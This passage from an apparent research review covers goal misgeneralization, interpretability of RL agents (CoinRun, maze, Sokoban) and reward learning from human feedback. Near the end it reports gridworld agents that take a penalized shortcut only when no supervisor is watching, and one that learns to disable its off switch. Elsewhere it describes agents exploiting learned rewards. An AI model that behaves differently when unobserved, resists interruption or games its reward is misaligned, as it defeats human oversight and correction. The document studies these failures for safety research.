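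To check the labels, they edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaws ended 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them.

An agent may not pursue coins even if it has a coin feature that raises the critic's estimate, because the actor's behavior can diverge from the critic's estimates, as it did at the permeable wall in Langosco and colleagues' work. Coins and long walls also appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result.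 Attribution can show which split a network uses, but training on these levels does little to favor either one.

### The diversity hypothesis

When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features were much harder to interpret and focused on irrelevant background objects. The critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how long each level takes.

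Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training environments are diverse enough at that level. Instead of memorizing, a network trained on varied environments is pushed to learn generally useful features, which people are more likely to understand. CoinRun's generator varies the layout of objects but not how they look or how the game works. Consistent with the hypothesis, they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects.

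To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then separately judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The table averages their results:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
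| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Interpretability and generalization mostly rise together, but the interpretability ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the critic's graphs. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

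### Changing one object at a time

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a critic by editing single objects. The PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft that generates a new map for every episode. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it.

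A player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. If the critic had learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, adding a diamond to the scene would raise its estimate whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. The experimenters made four versions of each scene: one with both items, one with only the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, and one with neither. The critic gave its highest estimate to the version with both items in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% if it ranked them at random.

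The same agent also unexpectedly ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. The agent is penalized 0.1 for each point of health it loses, but lava ends the episode without any penalty, so an agent running out of food or water can avoid further losses by entering it. The critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84% of these deaths. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behavior stopped.

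This looks more like reward misspecification than goal misgeneralization, since the original reward made lava attractive. But the agent trained with the penalty also got better at collecting diamonds, so the original agent was probably missing some reward too.

### One maze network, two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for goals in one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

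They first studied when the mouse goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to each, and the two paths often split at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. They collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model based on three measurements was right 82.4% of the time:

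- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were greater. The model makes about 38% fewer errors than always predicting that it will, so the mouse's choice depends partly on the maze, although much of it remains unexplained.

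The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising, because walls determine how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues conclude that visible cheese nearby attracts the mouse, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy falls only to 81.7% without this distance. When they fitted the model to 12 other networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it.

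#### The cheese channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activations followed it.

To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze, a method called resampling. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if it were there.

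In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior largely through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

Another test gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues measured how much resampling changed the probabilities of all moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% when the second maze had the cheese in a random place and 0.88% when it had the cheese in the same place, so most of the change occurred even when the cheese information stayed correct. Averaging over all squares may hide larger effects at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

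#### Steering the mouse

The experimenters could also redirect the mouse without retraining the network. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the cheese channels, to a high value, the mouse often went past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze.

This did not work for every target. To measure success, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move had the average probability, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11.

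Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must respond to cheese in other ways that the edits missed. The edits worked less well for targets far from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner. This makes sense if the edits imitate cheese, because the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how much the mouse values cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. The vector also worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting the vector mostly keeps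 information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network, which better fits both the lack of effect from adding it and the limited transfer to other mazes.

Adding a "top-right vector" drew the mouse toward the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

#### Goals that depend on context

This network learned to seek the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context, but the experiments don't rule out a single goal that weighs the cheese against the corner.

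On either description, a small set of test levels can be misleading. The mouse will seem to have learned the intended goal if the cheese is always near its route to the corner, and will seem to ignore cheese if the cheese is always far away. A measure that assumes one fixed goal could also fail here, as it did for the triangle that switched balloons in Orseau and colleagues' experiment.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

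A plan is a sequence of future actions, and reading an agent's plan could show where it is heading before it gets there. Researchers have looked for plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The network they studied most is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning algorithm, yet it solves more levels when given a few extra time steps to process the puzzle before moving, which suggests it plans.

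Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in three steps.

1. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the puzzle, so the network had probably worked out the future pushes itself. (Arghal and colleagues have since used probes on a language agent in a grid.)
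2. They watched how the predicted paths changed while the network was processing a level. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed course when the first route was blocked.
3. They altered the activations to see whether the agent would follow a different plan. In 200 handmade levels with a short route and a long one, they used the probes to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go.

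In the third layer, the alteration made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when the experimenters used random directions in the activations. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random directions. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

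In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on standard levels too hard to solve greedily. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Altering the plan for a box had the intended effect on the agent's next action in 49.3% of cases. This figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, because the network often did not follow changes that would get a box stuck.

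A probe predicted the agent's own path fairly well, but attempts to alter that path succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count. Probes can therefore find information that has little influence on what the agent does.

#### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps of a level, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the circling gave the agent time to improve its plan, and tested this in several ways.

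When the agent began moving in a circle, the plan the probe decoded had an accuracy score (F1) of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points per step otherwise. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

They also retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing. The smaller the penalty for this action, the more often the agent stood still instead of circling, while its total time circling and waiting stayed about the same. Most of the circles seem to help the agent solve the puzzle, though they look like a minor capability failure to someone who sees only its movements.

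#### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. They classified 59 of the network's 96 hidden-state channels as path channels. In a path channel for pushing right, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will later move right. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to only 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 channels that were not path channels.

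They could then study the weights that build the plan. These weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that determine how activity on one square affects the squares around it. The process works roughly like this:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets in the image and activate the first squares of possible paths.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time. One set works forward from the boxes and another works backward from the targets. Other kernels let a path turn, but they have smaller weights, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.
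3. Obstacles cause negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, which removes dead ends and lets another route develop.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To check the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the connections between two competing directions, and both paths stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. This is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism, because they predicted how changing the weights would affect the network on a board much larger than those used in training.

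#### Does the network have a goal of its own?

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares whole plans by their predicted value, and tentatively concluded that it does not search in that sense. The 2025 study instead describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning, and treats the activations in the path channels as a kind of learned value. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the network does build competing paths and choose between them, but only locally, square by square.

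Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this learned value differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the activations don't get weaker as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. The experimenters exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

The difference may lie more in how the network finds short routes than in its goal. In these experiments, the goal was always to put boxes on targets, and no proxy competed with it. The Sokoban studies therefore provide much evidence about how a network can plan, but little about how it acquires one goal rather than another. Reading a network's plan could show that a mouse was heading for the corner instead of the cheese, but only in a level where the cheese is somewhere else.

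### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to train a policy that is simple enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that uses PPO to train a decision tree. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on what the agent sees.

The paper applies it to DistShift, a MiniGrid task in which, during training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved the task, but its tree contained no general rule for finding the goal. The agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall, and not to step into lava. The experimenters could see from the tree that this strategy would fail in other layouts, and the agent did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with both in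 random positions, it solved the new levels, and its new tree included a rule for recognizing the goal and walking into it.

The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck is closer to a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, and "follow the wall" is more like a rule than a goal. Trees also limit what an agent can learn. They did about as well as neural networks in most of the MiniGrid tasks, but in a lunar landing game the tree scored an average of −57, compared with 241 for an ordinary network.

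### Known and unknown goals

In most of these studies, the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by moving the cheese. Bush and colleagues chose the concepts for their probes before training them, and an expert had to supply the rule about pickaxes and diamonds in Crafter. DistShift was designed to test for misgeneralization. This is a reasonable way to begin, because a known answer lets researchers check whether a method works, but it is easier than finding a goal that nobody suspects.

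The maze study also located the intended goal more precisely than the proxy, finding 11 channels that follow the cheese but no comparable set for the top-right corner. One reason may be that experimenters can move the cheese and see what changes, but they can't move the corner. The top-right vector changed how strongly the corner attracted the mouse, but the experimenters could construct it only because they already knew the corner attracted the mouse.

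Changing one thing at a time also works only if someone chooses the right thing to change. In CoinRun, the experimenters had to think of making the wall permeable as well as moving the coin.

Some methods need less guidance. Hilton and colleagues grouped channels without first naming the objects, and Elliott and colleagues used susceptibilities to identify important starting positions without a label for the proxy. But people still had to interpret the results, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels even in the well-studied Sokoban network.

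In a more demanding test, one team would train an agent with a secret proxy goal, and another would try to identify that goal from the network alone, without using levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. Generated environments are well suited to this because the first team would know exactly which goals coincided in its training levels. None of these studies included such a test.

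## Learning the reward from people in generated environments

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program computed the correct reward. For most real tasks nobody can write such a program, so developers use reward learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations, comparisons or other human input. Both the learned reward and the policy trained on it can then reflect a proxy instead of the intended goal.

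Suppose people compare pairs of runs by a mouse in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and they choose the runs that reach the cheese. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, which it can do perfectly by rewarding the mouse for reaching either the cheese or the corner. If it rewards reaching the corner, the mouse will learn to go there even if the cheese's location varies across the mouse's own training levels. If it rewards reaching the cheese but the mouse trains only in levels with cheese in the corner, the mouse may still learn to head for the corner, as it did when the reward came from a program.

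These errors need different corrections. If only the policy is wrong, training in new levels is enough, because the reward model can score any number of runs in them without more human work. If the reward model is wrong, new levels don't help until people have judged runs in them. Under a reward for reaching the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has zero regret wherever the cheese is, so the regret-based adversaries that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested would not favor levels where the cheese has been moved.

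Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which has the same form as the Elo formula for chess. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total learned rewards of two runs, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

A run that earns 2 points more should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts $r$ until the predictions fit the choices, using only the choices and not the reasons behind them.

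### Scoring a learned reward

In a generated environment, experimenters can hide the true reward from the reward model during training, then use it to score the learned reward. The easiest check is to rank new pairs of runs by the true reward and count how often the learned reward agrees. This can show that the model learned a proxy only if some of the pairs come from distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the true reward favor different behavior.

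A stricter check is to train a new policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. A poor result could mean a bad reward or a failed training run. To tell which, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also trained a policy on the true reward. If the learned reward function gives this second policy a lower score than the first, training worked and the problem is the learned reward.

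Tien and colleagues also compared reward functions directly with a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences that never change the best policy, such as units. Rewards learned from noisy choices were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect choices in situations from the reward model's training data, but farther from it in the situations that the trained policies reached.

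### Changing one property at a time

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) studied whether an agent that learns from demonstrations picks up what the demonstrator was trying to do. A robot with a gripper drives around a flat workspace with colored blocks and goal regions. In one of the eight tasks, it must push every block that matches a region's color into that region. For each task, people gave all their demonstrations from the same starting arrangement, and each agent learned from ten of them.

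Most of the test versions change one property of that arrangement. "Jitter" shifts everything by up to 5% of the possible range, "layout" places everything at random, and other versions change the physics or the blocks' colors, shapes or number. A scoring function gives 0 for doing nothing and 1 for perfect performance.

The experimenters tested two standard methods. Behavioral cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for fooling it. These are the average scores over all tasks:

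| Method | Original | Jitter | Layout | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

New layouts lowered both scores by 0.50, new colors by 0.25 and 0.45, and new shapes by 0.12. The agents therefore depended most on position and least on shape. In one task, the agent drove the same forward arc wherever it started. When a block had a new color, agents sometimes froze or moved the wrong way. Centering the camera view on the robot helped, because with a fixed camera GAIL scored only 0.03 on new layouts. Training on all eight tasks together lowered GAIL's score to 0.37 even on the original arrangement.

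Most of this looks like capability failure rather than pursuit of a proxy. Training from one starting arrangement gives an agent little reason to learn skills that work elsewhere, so the first condition for goal misgeneralization isn't met. Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations from which a person could work out the goal, but people use a lot of prior knowledge to do that. Even 14-month-old infants can imitate what they saw someone do with an object after its color or shape has changed.

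Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) extended the same idea in *DERAIL*, a set of tiny tasks, each designed to test one ability or expose one flaw. They wanted the tasks to be simple enough to run many times and varied enough to cover a wide range of problems. One task places the agent and its goal at random in a grid so large that the agent sees only a small part of it in training.

Another pair of tasks lets the agent either continue an episode or end it early. Every step earns +1 in the first task, so continuing is best, and −1 in the second, so stopping is best. Two implementations of GAIL did well only in the first task, and a third did well only in the second. Many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to the end of an episode, so if the learned reward is always positive, the agent is trained to keep going. Someone who saw only one of the two tasks might conclude that the agent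 had learned to value staying alive, when the cause was a programming choice.

DERAIL also shows how demonstrations and comparisons can fail in different ways. In one task, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and walks to the best leaf, while the learner starts in a branch that the expert never enters. The learner can find out which leaf in that branch is better from comparisons of runs there, but not from the demonstrations. In another task, the agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row, which a random policy does once in 1,024 tries. Learning from demonstrations worked better there, because with comparisons the agent must first find the path by itself.

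Freire and colleagues think this happens because the policy also determines which runs people compare. Suppose the policy reaches a good state that the reward model was not trained on. The model's rating of that state is arbitrary, so it is probably lower than the rating of a familiar, mediocre state. The policy then learns to avoid the good state, so people don't see it and can't correct the rating. Making 10% of the actions random in the runs people compared gave the most stable improvement. A bonus for exploring helped with the ten choices but hurt performance in the large grid.

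### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

The main experiment of Tien and colleagues used simulated robots, not generated games, but it shows most clearly how an accurate reward model can mislead a policy. They used the true reward to produce 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, trained a reward model on them and then trained a policy on the learned reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
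|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the worse policy higher, so the fault lay in the reward.

In the reaching task, joint speed correlated slightly with the true reward in the training runs, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the training runs. At those speeds, the small weight produced more reward than reaching the target did.

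In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward model assigned higher reward to a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a short distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the scratching task, the model gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

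These policies score well on the reward that trained them, so they count as cases of reward misspecification under the simple test that Langosco and colleagues proposed. But the error arose because the reward model generalized wrongly from correct choices, not because someone wrote a wrong reward. A policy can generalize wrongly from a correct reward in much the same way.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the model misused a relevant input. Penalizing the policy for straying from familiar situations, an obvious remedy, made performance worse. Hiding relevant information did even more damage. In a version of the feeding task where the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward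 succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this problem in gridworlds, using six tasks based on MiniGrid. In one, the agent must pick up a key, and most of the keys in training are yellow. In three others, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and becomes still when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing at the goal, where the water is still, so a reward model can learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

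Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, selects the run whose ranking should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and asks a person (simulated in these experiments) to place it in a single list from best to worst. A list of 20 runs without ties implies 190 pairwise comparisons. In a task with lava, the average return over five random seeds rose from 8.70 with ordinary preference learning to 17.65 with IMPEC, mainly because IMPEC learned the wrong reward on fewer seeds. In the key task, it rose only from 10.60 to 11.52. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

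### Two repairs for misgeneralizing agents

The CoinRun repair that Armstrong and colleagues tested changes both the reward and the policy. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compared images from the agent's first 50 steps in each new level with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original levels. From this comparison it learned two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level, and a person chose between them. The agent then trained with the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins.

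ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it finds the candidates. Similar published methods train several models that fit the same labeled data but make different predictions on unlabeled data.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the two candidate rewards without a human choosing between them. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 71.70% for the agent that used a human's choice and 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Averaging makes sense in CoinRun because an agent can often pursue both goals. It would work less well in the dish maze, where reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. Both would give the same average reward, so a prudent mouse would go to the nearer one.

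The repair assumes that developers can get examples of the new situations in advance, that one of the candidate goals is the intended one, and that a person can recognize it from an image. Armstrong and colleagues didn't train an agent on the true reward in the new levels for comparison, so we don't know how many of the remaining misses come from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

Unlabeled examples have also helped with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model must pick the odd one out of five foods. If four of the foods in every training example are fruits, "not a fruit" is a proxy that always gives the right answer in training. Reward models trained only on such examples often did no better than chance on other kinds of food, while a method that also used unlabeled examples of those kinds learned the right rule.

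Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model as the critic in Maze I, with cheese regions of different sizes in the upper right corner. The procedure had four steps:

1. The mouse trained for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, read text versions of the mouse's runs and suggested how it might fail in other mazes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
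3. The experimenters placed cheese throughout the maze, recorded 158 runs and formed 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair. They asked twice, with the order reversed, because it tended to favor the run it read second.
4. A reward model learned from these choices and replaced the original reward for the last 25 million steps, which took place in the original levels.

The mouse then earned more test reward than an ordinarily trained mouse at seven of the ten region sizes, and about the same at the other three. The method made no difference at the smallest size, where the cheese was always in the corner. A correct reward model can't fix the policy there, because the mouse still trains in levels where the cheese is in the corner. ACE avoids this problem by training the agent in the new levels.

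GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run through a maze reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, and the ones it solved needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for oversight, since GPT-4 didn't need to be good at the task to judge it. But checking whether a path ends at the cheese is much easier than finding the path, and many tasks lack such a simple check.

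The critic, GPT-4, also had more help than it might get in practice, because the prompt told it that the goal was to reach the cheese and it didn't have to infer what people wanted. In one published answer it listed eight possible weaknesses, and the experimenters acted only on the one about the cheese's location. The method is meant for developers who can't train in varied levels, but it still requires them to run the agent in such levels. The paper describes only one agent of each kind per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences.

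### Choosing levels and asking for reasons

Since human input is limited, it matters which levels people see. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied an expert who walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Their algorithm can move the walls between demonstrations. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions and builds the maze where a policy based on its current beliefs should have the highest average regret across that set. The algorithm therefore uses regret to choose levels for human demonstrations rather than for agent training.

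With two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the algorithm located all three goals. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, and random mazes also failed to reveal all three, partly because some were unsolvable. These failures fit Amin and Singh's results on the limits of inferring rewards from behavior. In a larger maze with continuous movement, policies trained on the learned rewards scored 71 in new layouts, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The score was 53 when the demonstration mazes were chosen at random. In two of three simulated robot tasks, however, random choice did about as well. The small-maze experiment also couldn't distinguish a reward for reaching the cheese from a reward for reaching the corner, because the goal squares never moved.

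People can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot arm that must handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red in training and always blue at test. Each preference comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger".

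A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents runs. Training requires the difference along that direction to explain the person's choice, and pushes everything else about the two runs toward equal reward. The table gives the share of picking comparisons that the reward models ranked correctly after the color swap:

| Training | Using object data | Using images |
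|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 0.540 | 0.167 |
| Two tasks, choices only | 0.600 | 0.167 |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 0.820 | 0.707 |
| Four tasks, choices only | 0.707 | 0.533 |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 0.773 | 0.960 |

A score of 0.167 is far worse than guessing and means the model preferred the red cube in most pairs. On the original colors, the same model scored 0.833. Part of the improvement with four tasks came without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so color no longer predicted the choice across all tasks. Reasons helped further. With object data and two tasks, the score was still 0.783 when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason. But a program generated all the choices and reasons, and real people may give vague reasons or not know why they preferred something.

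In *GRACE* (2025), a language model uses demonstrations to write the reward as code, which people can read. The demonstrations came from BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, and the code reached a reward accuracy of 1.0 on all 20 tasks. If every demonstration had cheese in the corner, code that rewarded reaching the corner could also score 1.0, but a person reading it could spot the mistake before any agent trained on it.

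## Oversight experiments: asking for help, side effects and interruption

Reward learning collects human input before an agent starts work. Oversight also includes what people can do while the agent works, such as helping when it asks or switching it off. To measure this in a small environment, experimenters need a score for what they wanted, and they must keep it out of training.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) gives every level two scoring functions. The agent trains on a visible reward, $R$. The experimenters also compute a performance function, $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and covers both the task and its safe completion. In most levels, reaching the goal square earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1.

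In one level, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. In another, the off-switch level, the agent must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the episode ends at step 100. A detour takes it over a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses these levels, gives the scores for each route:

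| Level | Route | Average visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Side effects | Push the box aside | 43 | 43 |
| Off switch | Press the button first | 38 | 38 |
| Off switch | Ignore the button | −29 | 42 |

The −29 is the average of 42 for an uninterrupted episode and −100 for an interrupted one. The performance function counts only uninterrupted episodes, so it gives the agent no credit for avoiding interruption.

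### Absent supervisors and off switches

In the absent-supervisor level, a shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The hidden performance function always subtracts the 30 points, because the designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

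Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each level. A2C is an actor-critic algorithm related to PPO, and Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. Both learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Both also ignored whether they could move the box back.

If the agent could not see whether the supervisor was there, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the tile, more than it would gain by saving a few steps. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. Inspections would change the agent's behavior without necessarily changing its goal, so they would work only as long as the agent could not tell when one was happening.

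In the off-switch level, A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption, and Rainbow did not. A2C learns from the returns that follow its own behavior, including those from interrupted episodes, so disabling the interruption raises its return. Rainbow uses Q-learning, which estimates how good an action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. When the interruption held the agent in place, the experimenters recorded its move as "up", into a wall, instead of the "left" it had chosen. The estimate for "left" therefore came only from episodes without an interruption and did not reflect the chance of being interrupted on the tile. Rainbow's result depended on this small change to the code that records moves. It meets Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement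 Learning* (2017) restates and under which the agent, despite the interruptions, ends up learning what would be optimal without them.

Scoring an agent on something it can't observe is arguably unfair. Leike and colleagues accept that these algorithms had no mechanism for doing well on the hidden measure, and they expected the failures. The levels are therefore more useful for testing proposed remedies than for showing that reinforcement learning agents misbehave. The failures above are also examples of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization.

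In other levels the two functions are identical, and the difficulty has a different source. In one, a bridge over lava is shifted by one square at test time. Both agents scored below −70 on average, sometimes running straight into the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode, which is a capability failure.

Most of the levels have a single layout, so a designer could adjust a remedy until it passed them and learn little about whether it works elsewhere. The levels have also been public since 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on text versions of them and leaves the objectives and rewards out of the prompts, partly so that a model doesn't act safely just because it recognizes the test.

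### Side effects in generated levels

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) replaces the single box with a landscape that an agent can damage. SafeLife is a gridworld that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each new cell in a blue target area, 1 for each red cell removed and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile and often lie in the way. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow patterns.

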